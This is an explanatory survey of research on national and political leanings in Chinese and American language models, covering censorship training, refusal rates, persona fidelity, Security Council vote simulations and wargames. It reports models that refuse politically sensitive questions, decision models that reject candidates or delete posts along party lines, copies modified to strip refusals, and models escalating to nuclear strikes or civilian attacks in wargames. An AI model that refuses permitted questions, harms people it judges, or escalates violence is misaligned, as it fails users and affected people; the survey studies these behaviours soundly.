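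Studies of OLMo's checkpoints have traced other tendencies to different stages of training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that a bias toward harmless options stayed flat through pre-training and tuning on sample answers, then jumped when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The bias did not jump in a sister model, whose pairs ranked the quality of reasoning instead of a chatbot's conduct. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that sample answers set a model's values and that commonly used pairs changed them little, because the better and worse answers in those pairs expressed similar values. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), the total share of bias roughly doubled to 35.8 percent with sample answers and reached 51.5 percent by the end of training. These results suggest that no one stage is always responsible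 and that much depends on what the maker puts into each stage.

Researchers can check that too, because the institute publishes its training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) sorted samples of the data for OLMo 2 by political leaning. In the pre-training text, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by almost 3 to 1. Among the sample answers used in post-training, political content was rarer, but the ratio was about 12 to 1. A similar count of how the data at each stage portrays China and the United States would show whether a jump in the model's leaning follows a change in its data.

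OLMo could show where national leanings come from for only one American maker. To find out why Chinese and American models differ, researchers would have to vary both pre-training and tuning. They could pre-train one base model with Chinese state media and one without, then tune one copy of each on sample answers from a Chinese company and another copy on answers from an American one. If state media matters more, the two models trained on it should favor China most, whichever tuning they got; if tuning matters more, the two tuned on Chinese answers should favor it most. The state media would have to be spread throughout pre-training, because adding it at the end, as in the Llama experiment, would exaggerate its effect.

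## Whether censorship training silences a model or changes its position

A Chinese maker must make its model comply with content rules before offering it to the Chinese public. Training for those rules could make the model stay silent on Taiwan and Tiananmen, or teach it to state Beijing's position as its own. Many tests count both results as pro-China, but the two would have different effects on a model asked to play Taiwan's president.

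### What Chinese law requires

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the requirements. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Providers must also use lawful training data, screen out illegal content and retrain models to prevent it.

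Technical standards turn these principles into a test. CEIAS reports that a provider must submit 2,000 questions covering risks from discrimination to violations of core socialist values, and that the model must respond acceptably to at least 90 percent of them. Either a refusal or an answer within the state's limits can be acceptable. The model must also refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless questions, so a maker can't pass by having it refuse everything. But companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves and can pick ones unrelated to politics.

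A model can do well on such a test without favoring China. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese for *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. Claude complied 98.3 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 95.7 percent, compared with 98.0 percent for Qwen3 and 96.8 percent for Kimi K2. Five of the 11 models from outside China met the compliance threshold. Much of the test covers content that American companies also restrict, such as discrimination. The gap between Chinese and other models was widest on China's constitution and core socialist values.

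In a follow-up test, the Chinese models met the rules more often than the others, 97 percent of the time against 89, but refused less often, 80 percent against 89. So they must have given more answers that the judges accepted.

### Filters, refusals and endorsements

A company can comply by putting a filter around its model. After an enforcement campaign in 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported that the company 360 had improved its software for recognizing and blocking politically sensitive content. It also reported that Baichuan had tightened its rules for collecting web pages, which keeps some material out of the model itself.

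A model trained to refuse sensitive questions responds to them with a stock phrase, such as ChatGLM's apology that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information."

A model trained to endorse the government's position gives the government's answer instead of the stock phrase. CEIAS describes a China Media Project investigation in which Qwen3 produced rules for its own answers. For questions about China, the rules included focusing on the country's achievements and avoiding negative statements, while for questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium, they called for a neutral and objective answer.

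Censorship training doesn't have to erase what a model knows. In a 2025 study, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers and found sensitive facts in the reasoning that the answers left out or reworded.

### Refusals on 145 questions

Pan and Xu measured how often four Chinese and five American models refused to answer 145 questions. The questions were about events censored on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and the subjects of Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked individually. They asked each model each question in 100 separate conversations. They counted a response as a refusal only if it was short and contained a typical refusal phrase, so long evasive answers did not count.

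In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

The researchers also found that about 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses missed all the key facts, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Baichuan refused more often than any other model, but only 8 percent of its responses missed all the key facts, so a model can refuse often without giving many false answers.

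Some of these answers come closer than others to endorsing the government's position. Asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall and wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, which is the official position. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu treat both answers as signs of censorship, but the one about Liu doesn't support the government's position. A model might produce it because Chinese websites have deleted most of what people wrote about him.

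Pan and Xu considered whether training text alone could explain the refusals. If it did, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which we would not expect if Chinese models were just less capable or more cautious in general.

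ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown a cause.

Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, and makers seem to have changed their methods since. Ozerov found that recent Chinese models endorse official positions more often than they refuse. Some do neither. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed who had documented the violations. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found balanced answers in only 17 to 41 percent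 of cases. Otherwise, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

Little comparable evidence exists about other governments. CEPA describes three recent European assessments, including one by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, but all three are about Chinese models. Russia's GigaChat preferred American accounts of history to Soviet ones in the test by Salnikov and colleagues, but that doesn't show how it would handle a question sensitive in Moscow today. American makers also train their models to refuse some requests, and Claude and Grok often declined to rate world leaders. But Pan and Xu chose questions sensitive in Beijing, so their low figures for American models don't show how those models treat subjects sensitive in Washington.

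### What remains when the refusals are gone

If censorship training only silenced a model, removing its refusals should reveal a model with no particular leaning. Companies and hobbyists publish copies of open models modified to stop refusing. One of these publishers, Interpretic AI, asked both Qwen3.8-27B and its modified copy 113 of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. The news summary *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026) reports that Interpretic's automated judge flagged censorship in 98 of the original model's answers and 4 of the modified copy's. Interpretic publishes the modified copy, so it has an interest in this result. It warns that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

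*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tested whether a model's position changes along with its refusals. It compared the original and a modified copy of two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company Nvidia. The models judged pairs of statements, one pro-Taiwan and one pro-Beijing. A pair's score is the probability of a "yes" to the pro-Taiwan statement minus the probability of a "yes" to the pro-Beijing one. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 give a score of +0.7, and a model that answers "yes" to everything scores 0.

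Ko took most of the statements from an earlier study and presented each one in English, in Traditional Chinese, and in a Simplified version that changed only the characters and not the words. These are the average scores for 16 pairs on Taiwan's status:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Nvidia, refusals removed | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
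| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, refusals removed | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

Qwen moved toward Taiwan's position after its refusals were removed, but the gap between the two scripts did not close. Poorer reading of Simplified Chinese alone doesn't explain the gap, because every model scored at least +0.92 in every script on similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea.

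Qwen's training seems to have largely silenced the model on the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 but given it a position on Taiwan. On Tiananmen, the original refused to answer 23 times out of 27 and scored about zero on three pairs of statements. The modified copy never refused and scored between +0.42 and +0.67, so the refusals had hidden much of the model's ability to tell the statements apart. On Taiwan, the modified copy still affirmed that the island is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional Chinese, 0.98 in Simplified and 0.80 in English. The division isn't perfect, since the modified copy still used official Chinese names for the events of 1989 as if they were its own.

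More surprisingly, Nvidia's original, unmodified model affirmed "Taiwan is part of the PRC" with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. It had refused only one of 243 open questions.

Ko looked for a source in 740,000 Chinese web documents. Among those that mention Taiwan, 14.5 percent of the Simplified ones contained terms typical of Beijing's position, compared with 3.9 percent of the Traditional ones. A model could learn from such text to answer differently in each script. Nvidia also used Chinese models, including Qwen and Kimi, to generate some of its post-training data, and the study can't show which source mattered. In either case, a model can endorse Beijing's position even if its maker didn't train it to satisfy a censor. Part of Qwen's position may also have arisen without such training.

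Removing a model's refusals can also make it seem to change sides when it has only become more likely to say yes to any question. In a pilot test, the modified Nvidia model switched to "yes" when Ko asked in Traditional Chinese whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, which suggested that refusal training had been hiding a pro-Beijing position. In the full study, the probability of that answer rose from 0.42 to 0.60, but the probability of calling Taiwan a country also rose, from 0.22 to 0.51.

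Ko tested only two models, both in heavily compressed versions, and the results depended a good deal on wording. When the statement named "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" instead of "Taiwan," the Nvidia model's figure in Simplified characters fell from 0.91 to 0.23. Part of what looks like a position may be familiarity with a sentence the model has read many times.

### Hiring, moderation and code

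A decision model is a language model that chooses between fixed options, such as hiring or rejecting a job candidate, and another program acts on its choice. It cannot refuse to answer, so censorship training can affect it only by changing its choice.

In November 2026, Balafoutis, Colville and Shih reported in The Strategist, an Australian website, that decision models built on Chinese models favor the Chinese Communist Party's politics, even when a Western company makes them (IANS, *Biased Chinese AI models gain ground as firms look to cut costs*, 2026). The models tended not to choose candidates whose interests included supporting independence for Xinjiang, and they were likely to remove jokes about Xi Jinping from a discussion board.

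In the second example, a model that has learned to avoid jokes about Xi may also treat someone else's joke as forbidden content and delete it, which penalizes the person who wrote it.

The results as IANS reports them could have a simpler explanation, though. A model might reject anyone who lists a separatist cause on a résumé, or delete jokes about any head of government. Researchers could test this by giving the same models a candidate who supports Catalan independence and a joke about Donald Trump, then repeating everything with decision models built on American models.

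Other work suggests that these habits survive when a second company builds on a model. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* describes tests in which developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance in them. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that a chatbot for Ugandan users, built on Qwen-3, repeats Beijing's narratives about China and also softens criticism of Uganda's government. A general habit of deferring to governments would explain the softer treatment of Uganda, but loyalty to China would not.

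The security company Hirundo reported an effect in a programming task that isn't political. It had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service for different clients and then attacked the results. At least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of the versions for an American defense contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. But Hirundo chose this task from 11 because it showed the clearest gap, so the effect is probably smaller in general. Hirundo could not tell whether anyone had caused the difference on purpose.

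### What this means for national roles

A model that refuses to discuss Taiwan's status can't play Taiwan's president, even if it has no preference between Taipei and Beijing. If a model has instead learned to endorse Beijing's position, it may take the role and then argue against Taiwan's government.

Endorsement can also spoil roles that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about Taiwan and 36 countries. When asked how Australia views the international order, which is close to being asked to speak for Australia, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's commitment to peaceful development under the Communist Party. On the ten most affected topics, official Chinese content displaced much or all of the answer 24 percent of the time in English and 59 percent of the time in Mandarin. This depended on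 the topic, not on whether the country was friendly to China.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

The figures are rough because Claude scored the answers, each question ran only once, and CEIAS accessed the models through a service whose providers may add instructions. One of the affected questions is about each country's policy on Taiwan, and for a country that accepts Beijing's claim, an accurate answer will resemble Beijing's position.

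Ko's study suggests that a clear instruction can override an endorsement. A four-sentence system prompt told the modified Qwen that it was assisting a user in Taiwan, that the Republic of China (Taiwan) is a sovereign state, and that it could explain Beijing's claims but not present them as fact. Its scores on Taiwan's status rose to between +0.93 and +0.97 in all three scripts. Its scores on 1989 rose too, although the prompt didn't mention those events. This is good evidence that models follow cues, but the prompt supplied most of the answers, and answering a yes-or-no question is much easier than negotiating. Ko tried the prompt only on the modified copy, which doesn't refuse, so the original might still have declined to answer.

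A role can even cause refusals. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction that gave models a dangerous persona, the Chinese models' refusal rate rose from 80 to 98 percent, while the other models' rate stayed at about 88 percent. A model with strict training might react the same way to the role of a dissident, although a dissident is not a dangerous persona in this sense.

Researchers who score role fidelity therefore need to count refusals separately. Suppose two models each play a Taiwanese official 100 times. The first refuses 36 times, about DeepSeek's rate in Pan and Xu's study, and is faithful to the role in 60 of its 64 answers. The second never refuses and is faithful 60 times. If refusals count as failures, both models score 60 percent. If refusals are excluded, the first scores 94 percent and the second still scores 60, which shows that only the second often departs from the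 official's position when it answers.

Having each model play both sides of the same dispute would also help distinguish silence from a changed position. A model that refuses whenever Xinjiang comes up will fail both as China's foreign minister and as a Uyghur exile, while one that endorses the official position will play the minister well and the exile badly.

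## How closely models imitate a nationality or a government

Researchers can best measure how closely a model imitates a nationality or a government when they can compare its answers with a real record, such as a survey of citizens or a government's votes at the United Nations. If it matters where a model was made, a Chinese-made model should match Chinese people and China's government better than an American-made model does, and match Americans and the US government worse. This pattern would not prove bias, because a model could know its maker's country better without favoring it.

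### Twenty models and two questionnaires

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how well 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country," describe them. In the other, a section of the long-running international World Values Survey, people rate 19 actions, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism, from never justifiable to always justifiable.

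Each model answered in English and in Chinese. The system prompt assigned the model Chinese nationality, assigned it American nationality, or did not mention nationality. The researchers ran every combination 20 times and averaged the answers. They compared these averages with the answers of about 500 people from each country on the moral questionnaire and of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the values survey.

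They measured how similar a model's answers were to a person's using cosine similarity, which treats each set of answers as a list of numbers. They first gave every list the same average and spread, so that a person who rates everything highly doesn't look unusual for that reason alone. The similarity is 1 if two lists rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose a person rates divorce, euthanasia and terrorism 9, 5 and 1, and a model rates them 6, 5 and 4. Their similarity is 1 because the ratings follow the same pattern, although the model's are closer together.

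The models answered both questionnaires more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the values survey, models were .30 less similar to Chinese respondents than to American ones. This gap was about a tenth smaller for Chinese models than for American models (about .285 against .315). On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about .18, and the researchers detected no difference between Chinese and American models.

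Much of the gap on the moral questionnaire came from statements about protecting others from harm, which Americans and the models rated much higher than Chinese respondents did. On the values survey, the models were closer to Americans on homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment. These are questions of private morality, on which the Chinese government does not defend an official position as it does on Taiwan, so a model could answer them like an American and still side with the Chinese government in a territorial dispute.

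The main analysis of the values survey left out five models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o, because they refused all 20 times to rate some actions, such as abortion. When the models played a nationality, only three were left out. So a role can make a model more likely to answer, although the dangerous persona that Cui and colleagues used made Chinese models refuse more.

### Playing the maker's own country

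Assigning a nationality had little effect on how well the models matched people. Giving a model the respondents' nationality instead of the other one raised its similarity to them by .014 on the moral questionnaire and .038 on the values survey, far too little to close a gap of .30.

Haslett and colleagues also tested whether a persona helps more when it matches the maker's country, as when a Chinese model plays a Chinese citizen. The interaction was +.013 on the moral questionnaire and −.014 on the values survey. Splitting each interaction evenly around the average effect gives the gain in similarity from playing each country:

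| Questionnaire | Gain when playing the maker's country | Gain when playing the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Moral questionnaire | .021 | .008 |
| Values survey | .031 | .045 |

Models were slightly better at taking on their maker's nationality on one questionnaire and slightly worse on the other, so there is no consistent home advantage. Both differences are statistically significant, but the analysis treats every pairing of a person with a model as separate evidence, which overstates the certainty of results from only 20 models.

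The disadvantage on the values survey also depended on the questionnaire's language. It disappeared when the questionnaire was in the language of the country being played, leaving a difference of about +.002, and grew to about .03 when the questionnaire was in the other language.

### Imitating particular kinds of people

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports no home advantage either. Its three models, from the United States, Poland and China, played 63 kinds of people, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education. For each kind of person, each model rated the importance of God 100 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The worst match was the Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, playing Chinese people. Its ratings differed from those of real Chinese respondents by about 3.9 points on average. The real respondents averaged only 2.8, so Qwen almost certainly portrayed them as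 far more religious than they are.

This is weak evidence about Chinese models in general. Qwen3-4B was about a third the size of the other two models, and the test used a single question. A model that gave middling answers for everyone would also do worst on China, because the averages for Americans (6.7) and Slovaks (6.4), who stood in for Poles, were closer to the middle.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, had models predict the answers of individual Americans and Chinese people from details such as age, income and education. Chinese and American models did about equally well on most questions. One exception looks like a home advantage for Qwen2.5, which correctly predicted 54 percent of Chinese respondents' answers on whether a rich person deserves better medical services. DeepSeek-V3, the other Chinese model, predicted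 36 percent correctly.

Qwen gave the same answer for 877 of the 878 low-income Chinese people it played. That answer was right for 55 percent of them, so Qwen did well by treating them as if they all thought alike. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulating answers to the European Social Survey, even though the prompts included 20 facts about each person.

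### One hundred and ninety-three nationalities

When a model plays a government, its opinions about other countries matter more than its opinions about God or medical care. In *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) assigned five models 193 nationalities, one for each member of the United Nations. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, France's Mistral and China's Qwen2, all since replaced by newer ones. In each role, a model read descriptions such as "wise and scientific" or "greedy and prodigal" and named the nation it associated with each one.

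The models named nearby countries more often when playing a nationality. When playing Eastern Europeans, they named Eastern European countries about 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 to 12 percent across all nationalities. In four case studies, they also tended to link their assigned country with praise and its rivals with criticism. They were most negative about Ukraine when playing Russians and about Pakistan when playing Indians.

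Across all nationalities, every model most often named countries from the UN's Western European group, which also includes the United States and Canada. The models named these countries 36 to 52 percent of the time and described them positively in 53 to 63 percent of those cases, compared with 30 to 44 percent for Eastern European countries. Three of the five models described Asia-Pacific countries positively slightly more often than Western ones, so the West's clearest advantage was in how often the models named it.

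Qwen2 followed the same pattern. It named the United States in about 21 percent of its answers, more than GPT-4o did, and China was not among its 15 most frequent answers.

### Caricature as a failure of fidelity

Kamruzzaman and Kim also gave the models questions from real opinion polls, 100 times for each combination. The table shows the percentage of Americans with a favorable view of a country in a Gallup poll, and the percentage of favorable answers from three models playing Americans:

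| Country | Real Americans | GPT-4o | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mexico | 59 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Iran | 15 | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Russia | 9 | 0 | 3 | 73 |
| North Korea | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and Mistral were right about which countries Americans like, but they made majority opinions unanimous. This is caricature, which exaggerates whatever is typical of a group. It can easily happen when a model plays the same typical American 100 times. If that American likes Mexico, a 59 percent majority becomes 100 percent.

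The models also exaggerated how favorably other nationalities view the United States. In a Pew survey, the share of people with a favorable view ranged from 44 percent in Hungary to 93 percent in Poland. GPT-4o gave a favorable answer almost every time for all ten nationalities tested.

Qwen2, a Chinese model, made a different mistake. The Americans it played mostly liked Russia and Iran. It seems more likely that Qwen2 had a confused picture of American opinion than that it gave Americans China's friendships, because its Americans never liked North Korea, which is China's ally. The model's small size can't fully explain the mistake, because Mistral was about as small and avoided it.

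Models can also fail in the opposite direction, by making countries too similar. Suppose 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another agree with a statement. A model that has everyone in the first country agree and nobody in the second stretches the 20-point difference to 100. A model that has half the people in each country agree erases the difference. The second model is off by only 10 points for each country, compared with 40 for the first, so a test that checks each country separately would miss that the second model erased the difference between them.

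In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each country's answers are from the average of all the countries. They do this for both models and people, then divide the models' result by the people's. A result of 100 percent means that the countries differ as much in the models' answers as in real people's. A lower figure means that the models flatten the differences, and a higher one means that they caricature them.

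When the prompt gave only the country where a person was born and lived, two Qwen models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama scored between 184 and 501 percent, so caricature isn't limited to models from one country. Adding detailed descriptions of personality, beliefs and daily life lowered the scores to between 14 and 59 percent. The researchers had drawn those details without regard to country, which may explain part of the flattening.

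The measure shows only how large the differences are, so a model that swapped the answers of Argentines and Germans could still score 100 percent.

Models also imitate large differences between countries more easily than small ones. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), prompts that named a country worked best where people's values differ from English-speaking norms in several ways, as in China and India. They worked worst for Britain, Canada and the United States. The order of difficulty was similar for all the models. Qwen's failures were especially concentrated in the English-speaking countries, but given that similar order, this may not mean that a Chinese model knows them less well.

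### Knowing a country without playing it well

Some newer models contain much more information about countries than these caricatures suggest. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and China's Qwen3.6-Plus on 40 countries. They asked the models to estimate the share of a country's people who would give each answer, rather than to answer as citizens. They then plotted the estimates and the real survey results on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression.

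When the prompt named the country, the models' estimates were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its real position. Without a country name, they were 0.49 to 0.62 units away. For comparison, the average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map.

A model with this knowledge may still play a citizen badly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes earlier research in which models could state how opinions were distributed in a group but often failed to reproduce that distribution when they answered as individual members. A wargame designer could therefore estimate public opinion more accurately by asking a model for percentages than by interviewing 100 simulated citizens.

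The models' knowledge was uneven, however. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries and territories they placed least accurately. Qwen was the least accurate model overall, so its Asian origin gave it no general advantage. The models' estimates were also several years out of date. On average, Gemini's matched values from 4.5 years before the latest survey, and Claude's from 7 years before.

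### Voting as a permanent member

A government casts only one vote on a resolution, so a model playing a government doesn't have to reproduce a range of opinions. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) had models vote as each permanent member of the Security Council on the 66 draft resolutions that failed between 2013 and 2024. They left out adopted resolutions because a permanent member can block a resolution by voting against it, so those had no "against" votes from these countries to predict.

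Unlike in Chupilkin's General Assembly test, the models in this test represented countries, and their votes changed with the role. GPT-4o-mini voted against 63 of the 66 drafts when playing Russia, but only about 11 when playing the United States.

The table gives each model's F1 score, which is high if the model finds each kind of vote without predicting it too often. A perfect match scores 100. The last row, calculated from the real votes, gives the score for a program that always votes "favour".

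| Model | US | UK | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 60 | 43 | 49 | 41 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 54 | 41 | 49 | 72 | 50 |
| Mistral Small (France) | 44 | 51 | 56 | 44 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 (China) | 48 | 50 | 52 | 60 | 59 |
| o3-mini (US) | 65 | 44 | 46 | 62 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 73 | 59 | 61 | 69 | 67 |
| Always "favour" | 33 | 35 | 46 | 32 | 33 |

Most models did better than the simple program, but not always by much. When playing France, GPT-4o-mini and Llama beat it by only 3 points, and o3-mini equaled it. When playing China, GPT-4o-mini did worse than the program.

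The first four rows are weak evidence of a home advantage. Among these models, an American one was the best at playing the United States, the French one at playing France and the Chinese one at playing China. If origin made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 32.

Results from the last two models, which write out their reasoning before answering, weaken the case that models play their makers' country better. DeepSeek-R1 played every country better than OpenAI's o3-mini did, including the United States. It scored 6 points lower as China than as the United States. The American models Llama and o3-mini had similar drops, of 4 and 9 points. The apparent advantage therefore depends mostly on Qwen2.5, which scored 11 points higher as China, and GPT-4o-mini, which scored 32 points lower.

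*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) also had models vote as named countries. GPT-4o predicted the votes better than DeepSeek-V3, scoring 0.82 to 0.72 on balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of vote equal weight. These scores combine all the countries, so they don't show whether either model was more accurate for its maker's country.

### The votes that models get wrong

The models' most revealing mistake was voting against far too few drafts when they played the United States. The real United States voted against 27 of the 66 drafts, not many fewer than Russia's 32. Llama voted against only 8 as the United States but about 29 as Russia. Qwen2.5 voted against 3 as the United States and 13 as Russia. Both models came closer to the real count for Russia, which has a reputation for obstruction.

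In a later benchmark, Choi and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 in place of Qwen2.5 and scored the direction of the errors, from too supportive of the drafts (positive) to too opposed (negative):

| Country played | GPT-4o-mini (US) | Llama 3.3 (US) | Mistral Small (France) | Qwen3 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +16.0 | +21.0 | +24.5 | +22.3 |
| United Kingdom | +20.2 | +21.3 | +19.8 | +13.2 |
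| France | +17.2 | +19.0 | +17.0 | +13.5 |
| Russia | −30.0 | +1.8 | −4.8 | +1.5 |
| China | −30.0 | +9.2 | +4.0 | +7.0 |

The maker's country doesn't predict these errors. Qwen3's scores for the United States and China both fall between those of Llama and Mistral. GPT-4o-mini is the outlier. In the earlier study, it opposed nearly every draft when playing Russia and about 46 of the 66 when playing China, which had opposed only 12. Llama is also American and didn't produce these caricatures, so an American origin can't explain them.

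The researchers describe the positive scores as a bias toward the Western members. But a "favour" vote isn't necessarily flattering to a country, such as when a model playing the United States supports drafts that the American government voted against. Some of the errors may also come from a general tendency to vote yes. When the same four models played ten elected members of the Council, such as Japan and Ghana, 38 of the 40 scores were positive. This tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Russia opposed even more drafts than the United States did and still scored near zero with Llama and Qwen3.

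### Poor knowledge and dislike

A model that imitates China poorly may have a bias against China, or it may lack information about how China votes. One way to distinguish these explanations is to compare how the model plays China with how it describes China when it has no role. Before the voting test, Choi and colleagues had the four ordinary models rank the permanent members on topics such as human rights and terrorism. All four, including Qwen2.5, associated China negatively with these topics. But three of the four, again including Qwen2.5, voted "favour" more often than the real government had when they played China, or abstained more often instead of opposing. A bias against China would not obviously produce those errors.

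One test in the later benchmark is harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues told models that a resolution had failed because of a veto and asked which permanent member had most likely cast it. The Council had actually adopted all of the roughly 650 resolutions. Qwen3 blamed Russia 351 times, the United States 209 times and China 77 times. GPT-4o-mini blamed the United States most often, 394 times.

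The researchers count these answers as bias because nobody had vetoed the resolutions. But the models had to blame a country, and Russia had voted against more of the failed drafts than any other permanent member. Blaming Russia could therefore just as easily reflect knowledge of its voting record as dislike of the country.

Giving a model more information is a better check, since facts about past votes should help more if the model lacks knowledge than if it is biased against the country. Choi and colleagues showed models similar past drafts along with the country's real votes and the speeches explaining them, and had the models practice before voting. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 28 to 44 as China, from 41 to 59 as Russia, and from 43 to 60 as the United Kingdom, a country it had shown no sign of bias against. Missing knowledge, or a failure to use the knowledge it had, probably explains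 much of the model's poor performance.

The same extra information lowered other models' scores. Llama's score when playing Russia fell from 72 to 54, and Qwen2.5's when playing China fell from 59 to 52. The researchers suggest that some of the models could not handle the longer prompts. If so, these drops would not be a sign of hostility either.

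## Crisis games played by models from different countries

In a crisis game, a model decides whether to threaten, fight or back down, often over several rounds. A bias toward its maker's country is harder to spot here than in Security Council votes, because there is no real record to compare the model's choices with. To find such a bias, researchers need models from both countries in the crisis to play both sides, and few crisis games have been designed this way.

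The best-known early games date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues, who ran the wargame in the Stanford HAI brief, had five models play eight nations for 14 simulated days, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis. Payne writes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and hardly adjusted to different kinds of opponents. Both teams tested only American models, so neither could show whether a model's country of origin matters.

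Payne's own nuclear games have the same limit. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played more than 300 turns, and all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

These games show how much models from one country can differ. Payne compares the three models with their predecessors in an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions about whether to cooperate with an opponent or exploit it. In that study, Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it left them much worse off, and Claude adapted to the opponent. The newer models behaved very much like their predecessors. Anyone who compares one American model with one Chinese model in a crisis could easily mistake such differences for an effect of nationality.

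### Why some games hide the countries' names

A model told that it leads Russia may act on what it has read about Russia. Researchers who want to measure a model's general readiness to use force therefore often leave out country names. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each play six unnamed countries in an air war. The setting was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and everything else stayed the same.

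Llama attacked civilian targets in about two thirds of its games, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. The region made no detectable difference to these attacks, but it affected strikes on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as ports and power plants. Gemini ordered 1.8 times as many of these strikes in the Middle East as in the South China Sea. So a model may act on expectations about a place even when the countries are unnamed.

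Hiding the countries' names also makes it impossible to test for home bias, because a model can't favor its maker's country without knowing which country that is.

### What models advise Washington and Beijing to do

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* takes the opposite approach, putting real countries into 400 scenarios written for "Actor A" and "Actor B." The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, made it with the company Scale AI. In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void and must either accept the existing border or rush troops into the disputed area. Actor A can be China facing Russia, the United States facing Mexico, or Germany facing France. With all the substitutions, the benchmark has 66,473 questions.

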